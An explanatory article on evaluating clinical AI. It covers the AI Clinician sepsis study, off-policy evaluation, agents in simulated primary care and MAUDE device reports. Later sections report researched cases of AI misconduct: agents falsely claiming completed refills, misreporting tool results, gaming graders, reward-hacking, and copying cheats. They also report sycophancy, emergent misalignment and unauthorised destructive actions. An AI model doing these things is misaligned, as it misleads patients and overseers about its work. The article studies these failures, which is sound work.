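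Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the program in 2018, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital into four-hour blocks. A clustering program then used 48 items, including vital signs and laboratory results, to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called "states". Fluid and vasopressor each had five possible levels, including zero, which made 25 combinations.

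The researchers used four fifths of the admissions to count how often patients in a given state moved to each of the other states after receiving a given combination. Survival to 90 days earned a reward of +100 and death earned −100, with no intermediate rewards. The program started from a random policy, calculated the expected reward for patients in each state under it, and switched each state to the combination with the highest expected reward. It repeated this until the policy stopped changing. The researchers built 500 models from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its value.

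The program was tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Those records didn't include 90-day survival, so the test used deaths in hospital instead. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' own. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program recommended.

The program recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Nobody had programmed that preference. It could have been a real improvement on ordinary practice or a result of how the researchers prepared and scored the records.

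### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new treatment policy would perform, using records of patients treated under a different one. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains the usual method, importance sampling, and shows how it can mislead. Three of the AI Clinician's creators worked on the paper, which uses records of sepsis patients from the same Boston database.

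The idea is to find patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and to count those patients more heavily. Each patient $n$ gets a weight, and the estimated value of the policy is the average of the weighted outcomes:

$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n R_n$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the patient's state at decision $t$, $a_t$ is the treatment the doctor gave, and the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose that treatment in that state. The $\prod$ sign multiplies the ratios for all decisions about that patient. $R_n$ is the outcome for patient $n$, and $N$ is the number of patients.

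In a simple example, a patient's care involved two decisions, and her doctor made the same choice as a new policy both times. The policy always makes the same choice in the same state, so the numerator for each decision is 1. Doctors make that choice in half of such cases at the first decision and in a fifth at the second, so her weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 10. She represents ten patients because only one in ten like her would have received both treatments. If her doctor had departed from the policy at either decision, one numerator would have been zero and she would have dropped out of the estimate.

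With enough patients, this gives the right answer on average, provided that the states capture everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. But a typical stay in the sepsis data had 13 decisions. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each decision, about one patient in 18 would match it at every decision. With 50% agreement, it would be one in 8,192. So the more a policy differs from what doctors do, the fewer patients can be used to evaluate it.

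When Gottesman and colleagues tried this with a policy they had trained, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 blocks instead of 13, so they were not typical intensive care patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. The AI Clinician's creators used a version of this. It stops a few huge weights from producing impossible values but introduces a bias. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, this method made never treating anybody look like the best policy. The only patients who match that policy are those who received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

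The evaluation also used a softened version of the AI Clinician's policy, which followed the program's own recommendation 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% equally among the other 24 combinations. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a single disagreement can leave a patient with almost no weight. If a doctor gives a combination that the program does not recommend and that doctors choose 30% of the time, the ratio for that decision is (0.01/24)/0.3, or about 0.0014.

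The difficulty remains in recent work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports the effective sample size for several policies on 500 patients. This is the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information. For one policy learned from records, it was 1.0, because a single patient had nearly all the weight. A weighted average would therefore mostly reflect that patient's outcome.

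That paper also uses fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the eventual reward of following the new policy from each state. This method doesn't need patients whose treatment matched the policy from start to finish. But where few doctors have tried a treatment, the model has to extrapolate, so the estimate is again least reliable for the policy's most original decisions.

### Discovery or error?

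In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised several of these problems about the AI Clinician. They started from an odd result in the original study, where a policy of giving no drugs had scored higher than the doctors' treatment decisions in most of the 500 models.

The program's creators, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Like Gottesman and colleagues, they attributed the score to the healthier patients whom the weights leave in. They argued that the same bias could not be driving their own policy, because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This answers the suspicion that the program had learned to do nothing. But by explaining the score this way, they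 also conceded that the scoring method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care, and a policy can benefit from a favourable selection of patients even if it does not resemble "no drugs".

Jeter and colleagues described how a program can score better by disagreeing with doctors over the hardest cases. Some patients die despite good treatment. Their deaths count against the doctors' policy, but they mostly disappear from the score of any policy that would have treated those patients differently. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring weights discard such patients whether the doctors or the program was right, and that nothing indicated their policy favoured the least sick.

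Learned policies sometimes go wrong in the way Jeter and colleagues feared. Gottesman and colleagues found that theirs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an approach doctors had hardly ever tried. In another of their experiments, a program that controlled only ventilation put patients on ventilators noticeably more often than doctors did. It could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could give them. The overuse disappeared once the program could also give fluids and vasopressors.

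Jeter and colleagues then built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients, using one-hour blocks of data. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their program advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a narrower group, and that one hand-picked patient proves little. They also pointed out that the patient's own doctors had tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours, probably for some reason outside the data. That is a fair defence, but decisions made for unrecorded reasons are also how confounding gets into the records, and there is no reason to think this happened only to this patient.

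Jeter and colleagues' most serious criticism was that the AI Clinician could easily have learned to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, which they regarded as plainly harmful. If a patient's pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within four hours, then the averaged data for that period may show normal pressure and a vasopressor. If the patient does well afterwards, that combination looks like good treatment. The reward would not correct the mistake, because it was based only on eventual survival and not on blood pressure along the way. Jeter and colleagues showed that nothing in the program's design ruled out this recommendation, but they did not show that the program made it.

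Komorowski and colleagues argued that giving more patients low doses of vasopressor was reasonable, because large volumes of fluid can do harm and a randomised trial published after their paper had found that earlier vasopressors controlled shock more often. They also defended the reward, because treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival. But they accepted that four-hour blocks were coarse and that the program "could have learnt some incorrect decisions", and they had never presented it as ready for patients.

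The recommendation could reflect a real benefit from earlier vasopressors, or the four-hour blocks may have blurred cause and effect. In either case, vasopressors, near-normal pressure and survival would go together in the records, so more records prepared in the same way would not show which explanation is right. The trial that Komorowski and colleagues cited is better evidence because it assigned early treatment at random, not by doctors' judgement of how ill each patient was. It supports the general direction of the advice, but it did not test the AI Clinician's doses or its choice of patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which reports a bedside simulation, describes the clinician's problem as the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which advice is better on average but occasionally bad, and comes without an explanation.

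The other evidence for the AI Clinician is also weaker than it looks. Mortality was lowest when doctors gave the doses it recommended, but Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the treatment of patients who were already more likely to survive.

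Komorowski and colleagues also showed that their model of patients' progress gave a death rate of 22.47%, compared with the real rate of 22.5%. But they simulated the doctors' policy, so the result is little evidence of what would happen under a new one.

The learned advice may also be unstable. Gottesman and colleagues trained policies on the same data with the same algorithm, changing only the random starting point for grouping patients into 100 states. The later policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. The AI Clinician used 750 states, so its agreement rate may differ, but a recommendation that changes with the random grouping of patients is unlikely to be a discovery about treatment.

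There is some evidence of how far the AI Clinician departs from ordinary practice. Its designers limited it to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen its preferred combination more than 5% of the time, and in the other 237 they had chosen it less often. The 2019 guidelines, which Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician co-wrote, conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for finding new treatments. A hospital could reasonably use such a program to learn which of its doctors' usual choices work best, but it should be much more sceptical of recommendations that hardly any of them have followed.

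### What later studies found

Sun's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* later followed up the complaint about four-hour blocks by comparing several block lengths. The best and most stable results overall came from one- or two-hour blocks in one of two training set-ups. These results were again estimates from past records.

A simulator can test a policy better than retrospective evaluation can, because it shows what happens when the policy runs. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes tests in a simple navigation game and in a simulator of insulin treatment, where decisions came at irregular times. According to the closely related *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, policies trained on evenly spaced blocks of time adapted poorly to irregular timing.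 The usual retrospective evaluation could not detect this weakness, because its data had been processed the same way. A team could therefore start a clinical trial because a policy scored well, without knowing about the weakness.

Confounding can also get into the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals and trained policies to choose among six drug strategies for preventing clots. The main reward came from each patient's disability score three months later. Matching records were again scarce, with an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

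The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 on the reward scale. With an added penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the advantage grew to 0.0101. If there were no real difference, a result that large would occur about 1 time in 5,000. The gain was small, since one point on the seven-level disability scale is worth about 0.17, but many readers would have accepted it as genuine.

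Rhee then examined how much of the reward merely reflected how ill patients had been on arrival, since a severe stroke usually leaves severe disability whatever the treatment. Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information that excluded treatment, and based the policy's reward on the difference between the actual outcome and that prediction. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. The earlier result had comfortably passed a standard check for hidden confounding because the check looks for unrecorded influences on treatment and outcome, whereas the severity of illness on arrival was fully recorded and was part of the reward.

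Rhee's correction may remove some real benefit along with the confounding, by up to about 27% by his own estimate. Adding that back would raise 0.0025 to only about 0.0034, so over-correction does not explain the fall. The study covers one registry and one kind of treatment, and it doesn't show that earlier claims about sepsis were wrong. Other teams can use its approach to check whether a policy's advantage remains once the reward no longer depends on how ill the patients were at the start. The check would miss severity that nobody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, mentions a clinician's overall impression of the patient as one such unrecorded influence.

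Only testing on new patients can avoid these problems, and the AI Clinician has had little such testing. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a British study in "shadow mode", in which the program makes recommendations that the doctors on duty do not see. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry for the next study, off-duty clinicians reviewed the recommendations in XP1. XP2 would run the program at the bedside in four intensive care units with 64 participants.

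XP2 was a feasibility study meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. It was designed to record technical failures and ask doctors whether they agreed with each dose, but not to measure whether patients did better. Its investigators planned to finish in June 2023. *AI Clinician XP2*, another copy of the entry, was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. No randomised trial of the program's effect on survival appears to have followed, so eight years after publication its estimated advantage is still based on past records.

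Such a trial would also have to account for how doctors use the advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed recommendations from the AI Clinician's model to 24 intensive-care clinicians working through real past cases. Many followed part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. A doctor might, for instance, accept the lower fluid dose but hold back the vasopressor meant to go with it. The patient would then receive a combination that the program would not have recommended and doctors would not ordinarily have chosen, and whose value nobody has estimated.

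### When a model changes the records that judge it

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model influences treatment, which in turn affects the next set of records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. One of the paper's examples is radiotherapy for cancer.

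Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 200 patients with advanced cancer. Half have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of those 100 survive the year. Of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts survival of 40% and 60%. The hospital decides to spare patients a gruelling treatment when their predicted survival is below 50%, so it stops treating the fast-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works best on those tumours, and without it only 20 of the next 100 such patients survive, so the hospital's decision has caused 20 deaths.

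The hospital then checks its model by comparing its predictions for a randomly chosen survivor and a randomly chosen patient who died. Before the change, the survivor had the higher predicted chance of survival 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, the figure is about 71%. The model does better on this common measure because withholding treatment widened the gap in survival between the two groups of patients.

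A different check, calibration, would catch the problem. It compares predicted with actual rates, and here the model predicted 40% survival where 20% of patients survived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent records. The retrained model would predict 20%, which would remove the discrepancy and make the case against treating these patients look stronger.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also conclude that a model that is well calibrated before a hospital starts using it, and equally well calibrated afterwards, has not changed the outcomes it predicts and so has been of no use in deciding treatment. Successful use of a model meant to improve care should make some of its original predictions wrong, yet hospitals often treat stable calibration as a sign that a model is working.

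These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. They also depend on how doctors respond to a prediction. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send patients with asthma home, deaths would have risen in a group marked as low risk, and a routine accuracy check could have exposed the mistake. The radiotherapy patients die as the model predicted, so the same check would not reveal the harm. To find out that treatment would have saved some of them, the hospital would need comparable patients whose treatment did not depend on the prediction, ideally because it had randomly assigned use of the model.

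## What happens when a system works out its own procedure?

The AI Clinician could recommend only the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor that its designers had listed. A language-model agent also chooses the steps that lead to a decision, such as which records to open, what to ask the patient and when to stop. Its designers write the instructions and supply the tools, but nobody sees the full procedure for a particular patient until the agent has carried it out.

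Little of the evidence on agents comes from routine care. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies and found that researchers had measured the accuracy of answers more consistently than the reliability of the steps that led to them.

### One prescription renewal, step by step

A designer may specify little of how an agent handles a prescription renewal. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated primary-care service in which each agent had the patient's profile, 15 tools and a short set of instructions. The instructions, which included no worked examples, required the agent to confirm important actions, ask clarifying questions when needed, and never stop a medicine without a clinician's approval.

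Suppose a man asks an agent like this to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can affect the kidneys. He doesn't think to mention that he recently started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. The ibuprofen makes kidney damage more likely. The table follows his request. In it, the agent can also write code and keep lessons from earlier cases, which the agents in PatientAgentBench could not do.

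| Step | What the designers fixed | What the agent chooses | How an unreviewed procedure can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | The profile and the tools for looking things up | What else to look up or ask | It treats the list of medicines as complete and never asks about ibuprofen. |
| Plan | General advice to ask questions when needed | The order of the steps, and whether to ask about his health at all | It handles the renewal as paperwork. |
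| Call a tool or write code | The tools and the inputs they accept | Which tool to call and with what input, and the whole of any program it writes | Its program reads 4 March as 3 April, so an old blood test looks more recent. |
| Check | The refill tool's own checks, such as whether any refills remain | Whether to compare the result with the request and the record | It takes a successful tool call as a sign that the renewal is safe. |
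| Act | An instruction to confirm important actions | What counts as confirmation | It treats the man's first message as his consent. |
| Store | The rule for which cases to keep | The wording of the lesson | It saves "stable patients need no questions" and applies this to later renewals. |

A pharmacist who saw only the resulting order would find the right drug, dose and patient. The agent's mistake was not asking a question, so a reviewer would have to read the conversation and know which question was missing.

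Some improvised steps are useful. For example, when a refill failed because the patient had no pharmacy on file, the better agents in the simulation added one and resubmitted the request.

### What agents did in simulated consultations

Vatanparvar and colleagues tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios, with another language model playing the patient. The four strongest passed 97–99% of conversations on clinical safety, which covers problems such as dangerous drug combinations and missed emergencies. The weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed 56%. They also report that this model failed about one case in six, which probably counts only the lowest of the five possible scores.

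Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the conversations and also took the top two places. Li, Luo and colleagues found in *ATBench* (2026) that automated judges often misjudge agents' actions, but here licensed clinicians also scored a sample of 75 conversations. The automated scores for clinical safety averaged almost a point lower than the clinicians' on the five-point scale. Lenient scoring therefore does not seem to explain the high pass rates, although the judges could still have favoured answers written in their own style.

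The strongest models did less well at triage, or finding out how urgent a problem is before acting. They passed 76–88% of conversations on this measure, and the weakest models passed about a third. Agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They had more trouble with routine requests from patients with complicated conditions, and often processed these requests without asking any clinical questions. The man taking ibuprofen would be such a patient.

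Vatanparvar and colleagues also found that the same model often screened one patient thoroughly and acted too soon with another. A clinic that watched a few careful renewals could not assume that the agent would handle the next one as carefully.

Some agents claimed to have acted when they had not. Qwen3-Next-80B frequently reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had called no tool. A patient who believed it might run out of tablets before discovering the mistake. The strongest models did not do this, but they sometimes misreported what a tool had returned. Some agents built on Claude models told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when they had booked it for 3 July.

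Vatanparvar and colleagues then wrote clinical screening and safety principles into one agent's design and left the underlying model unchanged. The agent's average score rose by 0.21 points, and its pass rates reached nearly 99% on all six measures, including triage. Designers can therefore close a known gap by setting more of the procedure in advance. However, the test was favourable because the team had used results from the same benchmark to decide what to change.

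### When a tool gives no clear answer

A renewal can go wrong even if the agent's plan is sound. Suppose the agent submits the order for lisinopril and the record system returns only a timeout error, so the agent can't tell whether the order exists. Sending it again could create a duplicate, and doing nothing could leave the man without his tablets. Unless the designers have written instructions for this case, the agent has to work out for itself what to do.

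In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults like this in simulated record-keeping tasks. They tested nine set-ups, all using small open models. When a fault occurred, the set-ups failed 32–68% of the time on tasks they could complete when there was no fault.

A fixed rule could be worse than improvisation. In 60 of the tests, the order had gone through but the agent received only a timeout message. One Qwen3 agent created five duplicate orders when it had no special instructions, and 51 when it had a simple rule to retry after an error.

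Zhan and colleagues then placed a safeguard between the agents and their tools. It checks that retrieved data belong to the right patient and, after a timeout, looks for the new order before deciding whether to send another. It prevented all duplicate orders in the timeout tests and raised the success rate on tasks that the agents could already do when there were no faults.

The results were less reassuring on a wider set of tasks, where the right action depended on details of the patient's record. With the safeguard, the model Ministral-3-8B's overall success rate rose by about 23 percentage points. But in the 504 tests that required a change to the record, the number of unsafe states rose from 172 to 307. These are forbidden changes to the record, such as a duplicate order or an entry for the wrong patient, not injuries.

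The model had not become better at making the required changes, so the improvement must have come from tasks that required no change. A hospital that looked only at the overall success rate would have adopted the safeguard without noticing the rise in forbidden changes.

The trade-off was reversed with Qwen3.5-9B on another set of tasks. Unsafe states fell from 12 to 0 out of 435, but successes also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. Zhan and colleagues traced the new failures to the safeguard's error messages. The original messages had identified the faulty part of a request, but the safeguard reported only that verification had failed, so the agent kept sending invalid requests. On the same tasks, the safeguard raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 519 to 726. Designers who change a fixed part of the loop therefore need to test how each model behaves with the change.

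### Meeting the letter of the task

An agent can also find steps that pass the checks on its work but do little for the patient. Doctor-R1, a research system trained by reinforcement learning to question simulated patients, did this early in its training. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, used another language model to score each reply on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy. The system repeated sympathetic phrases, which raised its empathy score but gave the patient little information.

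The researchers found this by reading about 50 high-scoring conversations a day. They then adjusted the reward to discourage it. In the published version, the reward for a reply is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_iS_i}{5\sum_i w_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the score for quality $i$, from −5 to 5, and $w_i$ is the weight of that quality. A negative score for safety overrides the formula and sets the reward to −1. A negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75.

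Empathy has a weight of 0.5, out of a total of 6.2 for all eight qualities. A reply that scores 5 for empathy and 0 for everything else therefore earns 2.5/31, or about 0.08, while a reply that scores 3 on every quality earns 0.6. Later reviews suggested that the changes had worked. But the scores still come from a language model used in place of a doctor's judgement, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of the physicians who scored a sample of 40 cases.

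Agents can behave in a similar way after training. Researchers use the term specification gaming when a system in use follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, instead concerns a policy trained on a proxy. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for specification gaming in eight settings, none of them clinical.

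In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete a series of written tasks, but the file for one task was empty. The program that marked the answers checked little more than their format. The model read that program and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. Similarly, if a renewal form requires the date of the last blood test but accepts any date, an agent could invent one.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level, and it rose far more on programming tasks than on others. Letting a model give up on an impossible task, or forbidding the particular trick, reduced gaming considerably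 but did not eliminate it. Several of the models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used small grid puzzles in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The agent receives one score, and the researchers keep a second, hidden score for what they want. One puzzle is a race around a circuit with arrows that earn points. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares to collect points, without completing the lap.

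Part of the problem was ambiguity, because the instructions had not stated the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one version of the Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. A version trained to reason scored 48 without that instruction. Reasoning training therefore seems to have helped in this puzzle, although it increased gaming in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests. In experiments with smaller models, training on the visible score widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores.

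An AI agent can appear safe by accident. In a puzzle that tested whether agents resist being switched off, a Qwen3 model earned a high hidden score by walking onto the square that could shut it down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. Similarly, a clinical agent could look careful if it refused a risky refill only because the patient had no pharmacy on file, but it might approve the same refill once someone added one.

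### Lessons carried from one case to the next

Some agents keep material from earlier cases, so a procedure that worked once can affect the care of many later patients. Researchers at Tsinghua University presented an early example in 2024, a simulated hospital called Agent Hospital. Its doctor agents saved the cases they got right. When they got one wrong, they compared their answer with the correct one and wrote a general rule. After about 10,000 simulated patients, an agent correctly answered 93% of a set of exam questions on respiratory disease. The researchers wanted agents to improve without hand-labelled data, so no doctor approved the rules one by one.

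Doctor-R1 saves examples instead of rules. It stores an exchange only if the reward reaches a set threshold. When a new patient says something similar, it retrieves a few saved exchanges, favouring those with high rewards, and places them before the patient's message. The designers chose the threshold and the retrieval method, but the examples come from the agent's own conversations.

These examples strongly affect performance. On HealthBench, a test made up of health conversations, Doctor-R1 averaged 36.3 with its store and 31.7 without it. When Lai and colleagues gave it randomly chosen examples, the average fell to 22.0, so it did worse with irrelevant examples than with none.

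A case that Lai and colleagues describe as a success also shows the risk. A 55-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes had sudden chest pain that got worse when she swallowed. The program retrieved a case of neck pain on swallowing, in which the advice had been to look for a problem in the throat or gullet. This steered the diagnosis away from a heart attack and towards inflammation of the gullet, which was correct. But if the next patient with similar symptoms were having a heart attack, the same example could delay treatment.

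Two physicians reviewed retrieved examples from about 30 cases. They judged 84% helpful, the rest neutral or irrelevant, and none harmful. The sample is too small to rule out a serious problem. If one example in 20 were harmful, a sample of 30 would contain no harmful ones about a fifth of the time.

The reward also affects which replies enter the store. A sympathetic but empty reply would qualify if it scored highly enough, and the agent could then imitate it in later conversations. Correcting the reward would not remove the stored reply, so the developer would have to find and delete it.

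### Models that change after release

A stored lesson can change an agent's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same, but developers also change the models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In one widely reported exchange, it praised a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

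The company's routine tests before release had looked good. If a clinic's agent had switched to that version, its manner with patients could have changed overnight, even if no one at the clinic had edited its instructions. A developer can prevent this by keeping a fixed version of the model for as long as the supplier offers it and repeating the clinical tests before moving to another.

Further training on a narrow subject can also change behaviour well beyond that subject. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. On a selection of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a class on security,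 so the flawed code alone was not the cause.

Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice. Their training examples paired ordinary health questions with subtly harmful answers. Models trained on these examples, or on similarly bad advice about money or extreme sports, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time when asked general questions, many of them unrelated to the subject of the training.

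One explanation is that training can make bad medical answers more likely in two ways. The model can learn to give bad advice only about health, or it can become more inclined to give harmful answers of every kind. Follow-up work by the same group suggests that the second change is easier to learn, and nothing in the training examples discourages it. Researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters, that grew stronger in such models. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

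The researchers deliberately filled the training data in these experiments with bad advice. A hospital's own messages to patients would contain some poor advice and much sound advice, so a model trained on them might show a weaker effect or none. The developer should still test the retrained model on questions outside medicine as well, because the clearest signs of trouble may appear there.

### Agents working in groups

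A hospital may divide a job among several agents, which creates procedures that no single agent planned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared lone agents with teams at writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents worked from 400 synthetic records, and the researchers tested each finished program on another 100, of which 28 described patients with sepsis.

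The task was to write a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The two goals conflict. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 patients means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. Keeping to $1,000 means treating no more than 14, so at least half of the patients with sepsis would go untreated.

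Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a lone agent, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and no more than about 5 points for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a good result on one task is poor evidence of how a team will behave on another.

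Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than lone agents to run the assembled program on patient data, to notice that it was missing sepsis, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap.

Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This permission needs limits, because in research outside medicine agents have sometimes taken destructive actions that nobody authorised.

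Agents can also copy one another's shortcuts. The evidence comes from programming, so applying it to medicine is an inference. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. When agents in teams saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared file, 94% broke it.

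Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. One reason may be that agents can learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat.

The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference was much smaller, at least in this case, if a new agent did the second problem and had nothing to go on but notes that the first had left (39% compared with 32%).

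Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Renewal agents that share a log could spread a shortcut in a similar way. If one agent skips the question about blood tests and the system marks the renewal as approved, the others may treat the omission as acceptable. Vaid's results suggest that warnings need to come before approval. When an agent posted a warning about a cheat not yet labelled in the shared file, 20% of the others cheated. When the cheat was already marked as accepted in the file, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

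## How much harm to patients has been recorded?

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulations or in tests on old records. The main public source on harm to real patients is MAUDE, a database of incident reports kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain incidents involving medical devices. For manufacturers, these include deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients may also report incidents voluntarily.

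### What the reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. Of the reports, 857 (91%) concerned malfunctions, 84 (9%) concerned injuries and two concerned deaths. Both people who died used the same home blood glucose meter, and neither report gave any reason to think the meter was involved.

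Other counts look similar. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists 489 reports about 36 of 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. An older set of 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, included 25 injuries and one death by the FDA's own coding. Injuries make up 6–9% of reports in all three sets. The sets cover some of the same years, so adding them would count some incidents twice.

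The glucose meter and a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes account for 594 of Babic and colleagues' 943 reports. The meter alone accounts for half of the injuries. It is debatable whether such meters belong in the count. The researchers who assembled the older set left out blood glucose meters because the approval documents showed no sign that the meters themselves used machine learning.

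### Sorting the cases by cause

The older set is still useful because the researchers read every report and recorded what had gone wrong. Regrouping their categories gives this picture:

| Group | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malfunction | 204 | The arm of a mammography machine moved without a command and struck a patient. |
| Bad input | 26 | Staff set the position of a patient's jaw wrongly by 1 cm, and the patient received too much radiation. |
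| Misuse | 7 | A person having a heart attack delayed seeking help because a home heart-rhythm monitor, which cannot detect heart attacks, gave a normal result. |
| Fault inside the software | 28 | A program rated blood flow to a patient's heart as adequate, and a second analysis found that it was not. |

The published breakdown does not assign one of the reports to any group. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, so the large first group is weak evidence about AI in general.

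Any AI behaviour that the designers did not anticipate is most likely among the last 28, but none can confidently be called unanticipated. A few are plain bugs, such as outlines in a radiotherapy plan that failed to save. Most are wrong results, and developers expect some of those. To call one unanticipated, an investigator would need to know which failures the developer had considered beforehand, and incident reports seldom include that.

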